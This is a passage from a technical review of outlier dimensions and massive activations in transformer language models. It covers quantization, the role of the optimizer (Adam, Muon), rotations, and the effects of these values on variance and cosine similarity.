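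Giving each token its own quantization scale confines the damage from a massive activation to one or two tokens. It doesn't help with an outlier dimension, which is large at most tokens and so makes most of their scales too coarse for the other coordinates. A separate scale for each coordinate would help, but it is awkward to compute with, because each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum over coordinates, $\sum_j x_j w_{jk}$, and a scale that differs between coordinates can't be factored out of the sum.

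Dettmers and colleagues solved this in August 2022 with LLM.int8(), which multiplies the few outlier coordinates in 16-bit precision and all other values, more than 99.9% of the total, in 8-bit. The method still roughly halves the memory a model needs. The table gives perplexity on web text for three of their models.

| Method | 1.3B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers | 15.91 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
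| 8-bit, with a scale for each token and each weight column | 16.82 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| The same, with outlier coordinates in 16-bit | 15.93 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

Plain 8-bit rounding makes the 13B model worse than the 6.7B one. Treating a handful of coordinates separately removes the whole loss.

### Model size and training recipe

Dettmers and colleagues described outliers as emerging with model size. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions affected rose from 35% to 75%. Even then, the outliers lay in only six dimensions.

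The jump is less clear than it looks from these numbers. The 6B model is EleutherAI's GPT-J and the 6.7B model is from Meta, so they differ in more than size. When Dettmers and colleagues ordered the models by perplexity instead of size, the rise was gradual. In the table above, 8-bit rounding also degrades the 6.7B model no more than the 1.3B model, and the large drop in performance appears only at 13B.

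They then tested whether the models depend on these coordinates by setting them to zero. In the attention test, they changed one layer's input at a time so that errors could not build up. The average largest attention weight fell from about 40% to about 20%. When they zeroed the coordinates and let the change carry through the model, perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%. Zeroing seven random coordinates instead lowered the average largest attention weight by at most 0.3% and raised perplexity by 0.1%.

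These results show that the models depend on the coordinates, but they don't show whether the coordinates supply a constant or information about the text. If a coordinate also carries a massive activation at the first token, some of the damage comes from losing that activation.

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, challenged the idea that model size causes the problem. They trained 6B-parameter models for up to 75,000 steps, keeping the architecture fixed and varying the training recipe. They then measured how much accuracy each model lost on eight tasks when they rounded its weights and activations to 8 bits.

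Stronger weight decay reduced the loss from 1.36% to 0.09%. Limiting the size of gradients also reduced the loss, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, increased it. Models trained in fp16, a 16-bit format with a narrow range, lost more than models trained in bf16, which covers a wider range less precisely. In one layer, the rounding error was 6.9 times larger with fp16 than with bf16.

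With the best settings, quantization reduced a 52B model's accuracy by only about 0.25%. Meta's OPT-66B, the OPT model closest in size, lost about 42% on three of the tasks. This is strong evidence that large models are not necessarily hard to quantize.

The evidence about outlier dimensions is less direct. No version of the Cohere models had any by the 2022 threshold of 6.0, including the versions that lost the most accuracy. Looser versions of the test didn't predict the losses either. The settings Ahmadian and colleagues varied therefore changed how well the models tolerated rounding, but something else must explain why none of the models had the extreme dimensions seen in OPT.

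### Why single coordinates are a puzzle

The large values in outlier dimensions are surprising only because they line up with individual coordinates of the residual stream. A transformer's design gives those coordinates almost no special role.

To see why, take any rotation matrix $R$. Replace each residual stream vector $h$ with $Rh$, each matrix $W$ that reads from the stream with $WR^\top$, and each matrix $V$ that writes to it with $RV$. The blocks then receive the same inputs as before, because

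$$(WR^\top)(Rh) = Wh,$$

and their outputs arrive in the rotated coordinates. RMSNorm allows this because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. Its separate gains for each coordinate would get in the way, but one can first fold them into the next matrix. The rotated model makes the same predictions with completely different numbers in its residual stream.

If training favored none of these versions, a strong feature would point in a random direction, and each of the $d$ coordinates would hold about $1/\sqrt d$ of the feature's length. In a model with 1,280 coordinates, a feature of length 100 would add about 2.8 to a typical coordinate instead of 100 to one of them.

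Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated what breaks this symmetry. They say that a model has a privileged basis if its individual coordinates have special significance. In a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter Anthropic model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 at least once in about 131,000 tokens. This criterion is much looser than the 2022 test.

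For a measure without a threshold, they used kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. For the coordinates $x_j$ of one token's vector, with mean $\mu$,

$$\mathrm{Kurt} = \frac{\tfrac1d\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^4}{\left(\tfrac1d\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

Coordinates drawn from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3, the value also expected when features point in random directions. Some studies subtract 3 and report excess kurtosis. A single large value has a strong effect because kurtosis uses the fourth power of each coordinate's deviation from the mean. If 1,279 coordinates follow a standard normal distribution and one more equals 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

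The kurtosis of the Anthropic model's activations was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the same vectors, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, so the large values were aligned with the coordinates.

They then tested three possible causes:

- **LayerNorm.** Subtracting the mean and applying separate gains both treat the coordinates as special. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with RMSNorm and a single shared gain. It performed as well as the original, and its values were at least as heavy-tailed.
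- **Rounding in the forward pass.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating every matrix of the trained model changed the loss less than retraining from a different random start did.
- **Rounding during training.** They trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. These models also matched the original's performance.

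The last experiment gave the best clue to the cause. In a model where every block used the same rotation, the residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the heavy tails returned when the vectors were converted to the coordinates in which the blocks compute. In another model, every read and write used a different rotation, and the outliers almost disappeared. The large values therefore appear in the coordinates in which the model stores its weights, and only when many layers share those coordinates.

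### The Adam hypothesis

Adam also works in the coordinates in which the model stores its weights. For every weight, it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient. Leaving aside a correction for the first few steps, it changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v + \epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Plain gradient descent, often called SGD, subtracts a multiple of the gradient itself.

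If two weights have gradients of 3 and 0.1, Adam's first step moves both by about $\eta$, because it divides each gradient by its own size. If we rotate the axes so that the whole gradient lies along the first one, Adam moves only along that axis, about 43 degrees from its earlier direction. Gradient descent takes the same step with either set of axes.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) shows that rotating coordinates so that they mix changes the solution Adam finds, but swapping them or flipping their signs does not. In a test on a small model made of two matrices, such a rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size and left gradient descent's solution the same to within rounding error.

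Elhage and colleagues thought Adam was the most likely remaining cause but did not train a model without it. Caples and Neuhaus, in a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, described training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients but treats all directions alike. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

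The paper calls this conclusive, and the comparison is clear for the model it tested. But the comparison doesn't show how Adam creates the alignment, which the paper leaves as an open question, or that replacing Adam would be enough in a larger model with a different design.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested more combinations. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule, and rotates the resulting step back. They combined it with softmax-1, which works like the sink logit in gpt-oss but fixed at zero. The table shows four versions of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters, all using a single shared gain in each RMSNorm.

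| Optimizer | Softmax | Kurtosis at first token | Kurtosis at other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Standard | 514.9 | 141.5 | 22.9 |
| Adam | Softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 22.7 |
| OrthoAdam | Standard | 446.4 | 20.2 | 23.1 |
| OrthoAdam | Softmax-1 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 22.8 |

Changing the softmax mainly affects outliers at the first token, where massive activations occur, while changing the optimizer mainly affects outliers at the other tokens. This is some of the best evidence that the two kinds of outlier have different causes.

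The separation was less clean in a Llama-style model of the same size. With the standard softmax, kurtosis at other tokens was 169.5 under OrthoAdam and 170.0 under Adam. Only combining OrthoAdam with softmax-1 lowered it, to 6.9. In a shorter GPT-2 experiment with OrthoAdam and softmax-1, average kurtosis was 3.0 with the shared gain and 380.9 with a separate gain for each coordinate. Adam is one source of alignment, and the normalization gains can apparently be another.

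Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of their parameters, which removes Adam's preferred coordinates. Elhage and colleagues did not see this effect, perhaps because they rotated only the connection between the blocks and the residual stream and left the coordinates inside each block unchanged.

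### Muon and outlier-free pretraining

SGD is too slow for training large language models, so later work turned to Muon, a faster optimizer that doesn't treat weights one by one. Muon writes the averaged gradient of a weight matrix as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain perpendicular directions and $\Sigma$ their strengths. It then sets all the strengths to one, at least approximately:

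$$U\Sigma V^\top \mapsto UV^\top.$$

If a rotation turns $G$ into $RG$, the update becomes $RUV^\top$, the same step in rotated coordinates. Muon therefore gives no coordinate special treatment.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, combined Muon with a single shared gain in each normalization layer and a pair of learned matrices. The matrices, one after the input embeddings and one before the output layer, can spread large values over many coordinates. To separate the effects, they trained versions of a 1.4B model on 100 billion tokens each.

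| Training | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for all weight matrices | 361.35 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, plus one of the two model changes | 66.69 or 703.23 |
| The same, plus both changes | 0.04 |

Muon alone barely helps if Adam still trains the embeddings. Every block adds to the embedding vector, so a preference for certain coordinates can enter through the embeddings. The full recipe also worked in a trillion-token run, where training was about 2% slower than with Adam. After rounding to 4 bits, the resulting model averaged 35.7 on ten tests, compared with 26.5 for an Adam-trained model. The model trained with the full recipe still had attention sinks but no massive activations.

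*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that this result doesn't separate the optimizer's effect from that of the model changes. The table lacks the most useful comparison, an Adam-trained model with both changes. Kaul and colleagues' GPT-2 results partly provide this comparison, since Adam still produced a kurtosis above 100 with a shared gain and softmax-1.

An optimizer without preferred coordinates can still produce large outliers. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimizers and measured the ratio of the largest value in each vector to the median. Muon had the lowest ratio and Shampoo had the highest, although neither has preferred coordinates according to *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*. Higher learning rates raised the ratio for every optimizer.

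Outlier size did not predict how well a model tolerates quantization. Vlassis and colleagues took 1.5B-parameter models trained with different optimizers to the same loss and rounded their weights and activations to 4 bits. Average accuracy after rounding was 63.88% for Shampoo, 62.51% for AdamW (a common version of Adam) and 47.75% for Muon. They argue that a large value in one layer is a poor predictor of how rounding errors grow through later layers. Better results after quantization are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks outliers.

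The choice of optimizer seems to matter less once a model has formed its outliers. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam and Muon for fine-tuning and found only small differences in activations, with lower kurtosis for Muon on four benchmarks. This fits a guess by Caples and Neuhaus that switching from Adam to SGD partway through training would leave the alignment in place, because SGD doesn't create the alignment but has no tendency to remove it.

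Training can also penalize large values directly. *TWEO* (2026) adds one term to the training loss and reduces the largest outliers from over 10,000 to under 20 without changing the architecture. Values above 10,000 are more typical of massive activations than of ordinary outlier dimensions, so the method may mostly address massive activations.

### What a rotation removes and what it leaves

Engineers can also remove outliers from a trained model by changing the coordinates of its residual stream. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) rotates the residual stream and adjusts the weights to match, which leaves the model's output unchanged. When quantized to 4 bits throughout, the rotated LLaMA2-70B kept 99% of its accuracy on zero-shot tasks.

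Kaul and colleagues describe the effect with a simple model. Suppose that a vector has one large coordinate and otherwise ordinary values:

$$x = \alpha\,e_i + z.$$

Here $e_i$ has a 1 in coordinate $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $z$ holds standard normal noise. Choose a rotation $Q$ that spreads $e_i$ equally over all $d$ coordinates. Each coordinate of the rotated vector is then

$$(Qx)_j = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d} + (Qz)_j.$$

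With $\alpha = 60$ and $d = 4{,}096$, the rotation replaces one value of 60 with a shift of 0.94 in every coordinate. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so no coordinate stands out and the kurtosis is about 3.

A rotation removes the alignment with coordinates but preserves a dominant direction. The vector is as long as before and still extends 60 units in one direction, which is now $Qe_i$ instead of $e_i$. The same holds for variance. Suppose that one coordinate has a variance of 100 across tokens and the other 4,095 each have a variance of 1. After a typical random rotation, every coordinate has a variance close to 1.02, but one direction still has a variance of 100 and accounts for 2.4% of the total. Distances and angles between vectors also stay the same.

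The difference is especially large for a token with massive activations. In the earlier worked example, a random rotation would typically give the spike token coordinates with magnitudes in the tens, compared with 0.3 for the ordinary token. The spike token's kurtosis would be about 3, but its vector would be about 155 times as long as the ordinary token's.

*OffQ* (2026) reports that activations still have a large variance after rotation, which makes 4-bit rounding unreliable. Its method spreads outliers over groups of coordinates as a shared shift. Quantization can subtract this shift before rounding, so the remaining values need a smaller scale.

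A model can therefore still have a dominant direction when its kurtosis is near 3 or its maximum activation has fallen. In a 350-million-parameter GPT-2, Kaul and colleagues' changes lowered the average maximum at tokens after the first from 3,801 to 333. If the model has GPT-2 Medium's usual width of 1,024, rotating a value of 3,801 would leave about 120 in a typical coordinate and perhaps 400 in the largest. Most of the drop could come from spreading the same direction over more coordinates. At the first token, the maximum fell from 40,196 to 388, far more than spreading alone would explain, so those vectors must have become shorter.

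### Dimensions that favour frequent tokens

A large feature may still have a purpose even if Adam only determines where it ends up. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found such a purpose in the last layer. They had eight models predict the next token for 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median activation was among the largest 1% of all magnitudes in that layer. Most of the last layer's outlier dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers.

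They then set all the outlier dimensions to zero. Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy | Accuracy without them | Distinct tokens predicted | Distinct tokens without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
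| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

In the first five models, accuracy fell and the predictions became more varied, because outlier dimensions push predictions toward a few common tokens. Macocco and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment on Pythia-12B, keeping only its 36 outlier dimensions and zeroing the other 5,084. The model then predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and used only 195 different tokens in all. It was still right 4.7% of the time, since "the" and "a" are often correct.

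A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its last-layer vector and that token's row in the output matrix. In Pythia-12B, the outlier dimensions add about 5 to the score of "the" even when the model correctly predicts another token. For the model to predict a rarer word such as "States", the other dimensions have to outweigh this addition. The outlier dimensions act much like a constant bias toward common words, while the other dimensions adapt the prediction to the context. Replacing the outlier dimensions with their means instead of zero would test this directly.

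At training step 500, Pythia-12B already overused words such as "the" and "of" but had only one outlier dimension. It had 22 by step 3,000 and 38 by step 4,000, but removing them did clear damage only later in training. The model apparently learned to favour common words first and later came to rely on a few dimensions to do so.

This account fits five of the eight models. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the contributions of the outlier dimensions nearly cancel, and removing them has little effect. In Stable-12B, removing them has a large effect, but they favour no particular token. Macocco and colleagues also cite an earlier study of BERT in which removing outliers had the opposite effect and led the model to predict more common words, though the dimensions were selected differently.

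These dimensions differ from massive activations in that they are large for most inputs, and Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations when they tested the last layer for them. Their results are also compatible with the Adam hypothesis, because a model trained without preferred coordinates could favour common words just as strongly, using a direction spread over all its coordinates.

### Dimensions that separate classes after fine-tuning

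In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) looked for task information in the outlier dimensions of eight small models. They fine-tuned the models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. They defined an outlier dimension as one whose variance across sentences is at least five times the average. Such dimensions differ from massive activations, which vary little from text to text.

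For each fine-tuned model, they used 500 training sentences to find the dimension with the highest variance. They then classified sentences by whether the value in that dimension alone was above or below a threshold, chosen for its accuracy on the training data. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five tasks and four training runs.

| Model | Full model | One dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.90% | 79.66% |
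| ALBERT | 85.38% | 80.13% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.06% | 74.71% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.69% | 75.02% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.23% | 65.84% |
| BERT | 83.58% | 69.43% |
| DistilBERT | 80.48% | 63.94% |
| RoBERTa | 88.17% | 71.21% |

On film reviews, a single dimension of GPT-2 reaches 91.69% accuracy, compared with 91.77% for the full model. Results vary widely between tasks, though. In Pythia-410M, one dimension matches the full model's 91.41% on a question-answering task but gets only 47.66% on a test of logical entailment, which is worse than guessing.

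Rudman and colleagues found that predictions made from a single dimension were generally more accurate when that dimension had higher variance, but the highest-variance dimension was not always the most accurate. In BERT, using only the highest-variance dimension lost 22.66% of the full model's accuracy on the question-answering task, while using only the dimension with the fifth-highest variance lost 0.56%.

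The word "knowledge" in the title may be too strong, because all these classifications come after fine-tuning. Training a model to separate two classes moves their vectors apart, and the difference could easily appear in a dimension that already varies a lot. Rudman and colleagues found that outlier dimensions from pretraining persist through fine-tuning, but this shows only that the same dimensions remain outliers, not that they held information about film reviews beforehand.

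### Domain-critical dimensions

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) argue in *Embracing Anisotropy* that, in models they did not fine-tune themselves, the largest dimensions detect subjects such as biology and mathematics, and that researchers can find these dimensions by size alone. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with 50 questions per subject for finding dimensions and another 50 for evaluation.

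They first set one dimension at a time to zero in every layer and, for each subject, identified the dimension whose removal lowered accuracy the most. Removing that dimension lowered accuracy on average from 56.53% to 41.97% in Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model, and from 73.30% to 21.97% in Qwen3-8B. The latter is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model had broken down generally rather than only losing its knowledge of a subject.

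Testing every dimension is slow, so Roh and colleagues proposed a score based on activations. For dimension $j$, with $h^n_{l,t,j}$ as its value in layer $l$ at token $t$ of prompt $n$,

$$s_j = \frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} h^n_{l,t,j}\right|.$$

On average, the 100 dimensions with the highest scores included 89.39% of the ten most harmful dimensions from the first experiment, so size is a good guide to which dimensions a model depends on.

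It is less clear that the dimensions represent subjects. The top-ranked dimension in Gemma, number 334, has an average value of 2,048 at the BOS token of a biology question and 324 at the next token, "The". The next highest values are 147 at "biology", 139 at "Energy" and 138 at "Krebs", close to the 132 at "school". In a prompt of 150 tokens, the BOS value alone would add nearly 14 to the average used in the score. A dimension can therefore rank highly because of a massive activation at one token, regardless of its values at other tokens.

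Dimension 334 has a massive value at the BOS token and fairly large values at many others. Zeroing it removes both, so the resulting damage doesn't show which the model depends on. Dimension 2106 is a better candidate for a subject detector. Its largest values in the same question are only about 44, and they occur at words such as "ATP", "respiration" and "phosphorylation". In mathematics questions, however, over half of its top tokens were general words.

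Roh and colleagues then used the dimensions to improve the model's answers. For each subject, they subtracted the mean activation over questions that Gemma had answered incorrectly from the mean over those it had answered correctly. They added this steering vector either in full or only in the highest-scoring dimensions. The full vector raised accuracy by an average of 1.51 percentage points, and the restricted one by 3.09. The restricted vector did better in 34 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 18.

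This comparison favours the restricted vector, but the improvement is small. With 50 questions per subject, each correct answer is worth two points, so the average gain is about one and a half questions. Roh and colleagues also report the best result for each method over all the settings they tried, which makes both gains look larger than they would with settings fixed in advance. Restricting the vector can improve steering even if the dimensions don't represent subjects, for example by leaving out thousands of small differences that are mostly noise.

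## How one direction dominates variance and similarity

A single token with massive activations can account for more than 99% of the total squared length of all the vectors in a short text. The results of methods that sum squares over tokens then mostly reflect that one token. Outlier dimensions cause a related problem for cosine similarity, because coordinates that are large at every token make unrelated tokens look alike. The severity of each problem depends on which tokens a researcher includes and whether they subtract the mean first.

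### One long vector is enough

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a token with a very long vector forces the whole set of activations towards a single direction. Put the residual stream vectors of a text into a matrix $X$ with one row per token, starting with the first token, $x_0$. Then define

$$M = \lVert x_0\rVert^2, \qquad R = \sum_{i\neq 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac1R\sum_{i\neq 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i.$$

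$M$ is the squared length of the first token's vector, $R$ is the combined squared length of all the others, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between token $i$ and the first token. The number $\alpha$ is 0 if all other vectors are perpendicular to the first and 1 if they all lie along the same line. The theorem concerns $\sigma_1$, the largest singular value of $X$:

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R.$$

The quantity $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest sum of squared projections that the token vectors can have onto a single direction. Along the direction of the first token, that token contributes its full squared length $M$ and the other tokens together contribute $\alpha R$, so $\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$.

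The total squared length of all the vectors is $M+R$, so the share that lies along the top direction is at least

$$\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}.$$

### Text length and the choice of tokens

In the earlier worked example, the spike token's vector has a length of about 2,968 and an ordinary token's has a length of 19.2. Suppose all the ordinary vectors are perpendicular to the spike token's, so $\alpha = 0$. In a text of 128 tokens, $M$ is about 8.81 million and $R$ is 127 × 19.2², or about 47,000. The spike token's direction therefore holds about 99.5% of the total squared length. With 4,096 tokens, $R$ grows to 1.51 million and the share falls to about 85%. The share would fall to half at about 24,000 tokens.

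The effect persists when many short texts are combined, because each text adds its own first token, and the activations of these tokens all point in nearly the same direction. In a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, that direction still accounts for 99.5% of the variance. This matters for sparse autoencoders, which are usually trained on data from many separate texts.

Leaving out the first token helps only if no other spike tokens remain. In LLaMA2-7B, the first period or newline can also have massive activations. Suppose the first token is removed, but one of these tokens remains with two large values of 802 and −477, alongside 126 ordinary tokens. One direction still accounts for about 95% of the variance. If both spike tokens were removed and the ordinary vectors pointed in random directions, the top direction would account for only about 1%. The figure would be higher for real activations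 because ordinary tokens also share some directions.

The bound is close to the actual value in the middle layers of Pythia 410M and Llama-3-8B, where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that $\sigma_1^2$ was nearly equal to $M$ alone. The bound was loose, as expected, in early layers without massive activations. Their proof uses one massive token, but they note that several such tokens would also concentrate the activations in a few directions.

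Only the ratio between $M$ and $R$ matters, so a model can reach the same ratio in different ways. In Gemma 7B, all vectors already have large norms after the embedding layer. The BOS token's vector stays large while the others shrink, and the others grow again near the final layer.

### Does the model compress information?

Earlier researchers called the concentration in middle layers a "compression valley" and measured it with an entropy. If $p_j$ is the share of squared length along the $j$-th singular direction,

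$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

If 128 directions were equally strong, the entropy would be 7 bits. In the 128-token example, it is at most about 0.08 bits.

When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues discarded the first feed-forward block's output at the BOS token in Llama-3-8B, entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. They give these values in bits but label the plots as normalized entropy, which has a maximum of 1. The values are probably normalized. At 0.5 bits, one direction would still hold at least 89% of the total squared length, which is unlikely when the BOS vector was at most twice as long as the others. In Qwen2-7B and Pythia 410M, where massive activations build up in stages, blocking every stage removed the collapse completely.

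They take the valley as a sign that models compress information in their middle layers, and connect it with the finding that these layers often give the best vectors for classifying text. The theorem doesn't establish this connection, because a long vector at the first token lowers the entropy of the whole matrix even if every other vector stays the same. To test whether a model compresses the content of a text, researchers would need to measure the entropy again without the spike tokens.

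The collapse appears early in training. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran one mathematics question through checkpoints of Pythia 410M, 6.9B and 12B. The long BOS vector, the low entropy and the attention sinks were all absent at step 1 and present by around step 1,000 of 143,000. They tested no checkpoints in between, so the change could have happened well before step 1,000.

### Squared length and variance

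The theorem uses the vectors as they are, while principal component analysis (PCA) normally subtracts their mean first. PCA then finds the direction along which the centred vectors vary most, called the first principal component (PC1), followed by further perpendicular directions in decreasing order of variance. Researchers often measure effective dimension by the number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance.

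Subtracting the mean has almost no effect on a rare spike. If one token out of $T$ has a very long vector, that vector moves the mean by only $1/T$ of its length, and a fraction $1 - 1/T$ of the variance along its direction remains. But if a coordinate is large at every token, subtracting the mean removes all of its constant part. The table compares the two cases, assuming the rest of each vector points in a random direction.

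| Tokens in the analysis | Top direction's share of squared length | Top direction's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 128, one of them a spike token | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 4,096, one of them a spike token | 85% | 85% |
| 4,096 ordinary tokens, each with a value of 60 in the same coordinate | 91% | about 0.1% |

A report that one direction "explains 90%" of the activations is therefore hard to interpret unless it states whether the researchers subtracted the mean.

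Centring also doesn't make it safe to analyze first tokens alone. In LLaMA2-7B, it would remove the massive activation's average value of 2,557 but leave its standard deviation of 141, about 700 times the typical activation of 0.2.

### Why studies report different effective dimensions

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, ran English sentences through models from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B and kept only the vectors at selected nouns, verbs and adjectives. The table shows the effective dimension of these vectors, which is the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of their variance.

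| Model | Coordinates | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 838 | 1 | 914 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 1,129 | 794 | 611 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |

The models that collapse to one component also have very large activations. Activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000 in the middle layers, while those in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B reached 30 to 40, and only in the final layers.

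The low maximum for Llama is surprising because other researchers have found massive activations in the same family, but the choice of tokens probably explains it. Llama models normally receive a BOS token, which carries the massive activations and is never one of the selected words. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 normally receive no BOS token, so a noun or verb at the start of a sentence is the first token and carries the massive activations.

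A few such words would be enough for one direction to dominate the variance. If one selected word in a thousand has a value of 8,000 in one coordinate, that adds 64,000 to the average squared length. An ordinary vector in Qwen2.5-1.5B has a squared length of about 1,500 if its other coordinates are around 1 in size. OLMo-2 may have low values for a different reason, since it normalizes the output of attention blocks instead of the input.

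Results from Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, support this explanation. They analyzed eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on 100 instruction texts, using vectors from all token positions in each text prefix instead of selected words. Their participation ratio measures how evenly the variance is spread over the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the centred activations' covariance matrix:

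$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac1K\,\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of eigenvalues. The ratio is 1 if all directions have equal variance and $1/K$ if one direction has all the variance. In the middle layers, it fell to about $1/K$ in all eight models, including Llama-3-8B.

Chakraborty and colleagues base their main comparison on the last layer, where the concentration is much milder. For Qwen2.5-14B, they report a ratio of about 0.004 on 1,000 texts. With 5,120 coordinates, this corresponds to about 20 equally strong directions, so no single direction can hold more than roughly a quarter of the variance. The earlier account of massive activations predicts this difference between layers, since blocks near the end of the model cancel most of the large values.

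They suggest that the middle layers turn the text into abstract, compact signals. Spike tokens are a simpler explanation, as they are for the compression valley. They report that their rankings of models stayed the same when they gave less weight to outlier dimensions, but these rankings use the last layer, so this result doesn't show what happens in the middle layers.

A direction with little variance can still carry useful information. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one component explains 90% of the variance, yet a linear probe by Li and Subramani identified grammatical forms such as plural and past tense with 95.9% accuracy.

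### How a few coordinates control cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

In cosine similarity, each coordinate contributes the product of its two values to the dot product, so a coordinate that is large in both vectors can outweigh thousands of others. For example, $a = (60, 1, -1, 2)$ and $b = (60, -1, 1, -2)$ have a similarity of 0.997, even though their last three coordinates are exact opposites and would give −1 on their own.

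The effect is nearly as strong in a vector of realistic size. Two unrelated vectors with 4,095 coordinates of about 0.3 in magnitude have a cosine similarity near zero. Adding one more coordinate of 60 to both vectors raises the similarity to 0.91. The same problem arises when researchers compare the directions of two linear probes.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) described this problem in *All Bark and No Bite* before massive activations had a name. They called the responsible coordinates "rogue dimensions" and found that these were especially sensitive to periods and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of tokens in the first position had an average similarity above 0.99. For tokens in other positions, the average was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. The high similarity in the first position fits the later finding that the vectors of spike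 tokens point in almost the same direction, whatever the word.

They corrected the similarities by standardizing each coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation). They also concluded that rogue dimensions contribute little to a model's behaviour. Dettmers and colleagues found that zeroing outlier coordinates sharply raised perplexity in larger models, which contradicts this conclusion for those models.

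A shared mean has the same effect as a large constant coordinate. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, averaged the vectors of each of 1,000 common tokens over many texts. In the last layer of GPT-2, the overall mean of these averages had a length of 379, but a typical token's average was only 115 away from it. If the deviations from the mean are unrelated, two tokens have a similarity of about

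$$\frac{379^2}{379^2+115^2} \approx 0.92.$$

Adler and colleagues therefore subtract the mean before calculating any similarity. This removes the constant part of an outlier dimension but not its variation from token to token.

### When other measures work better

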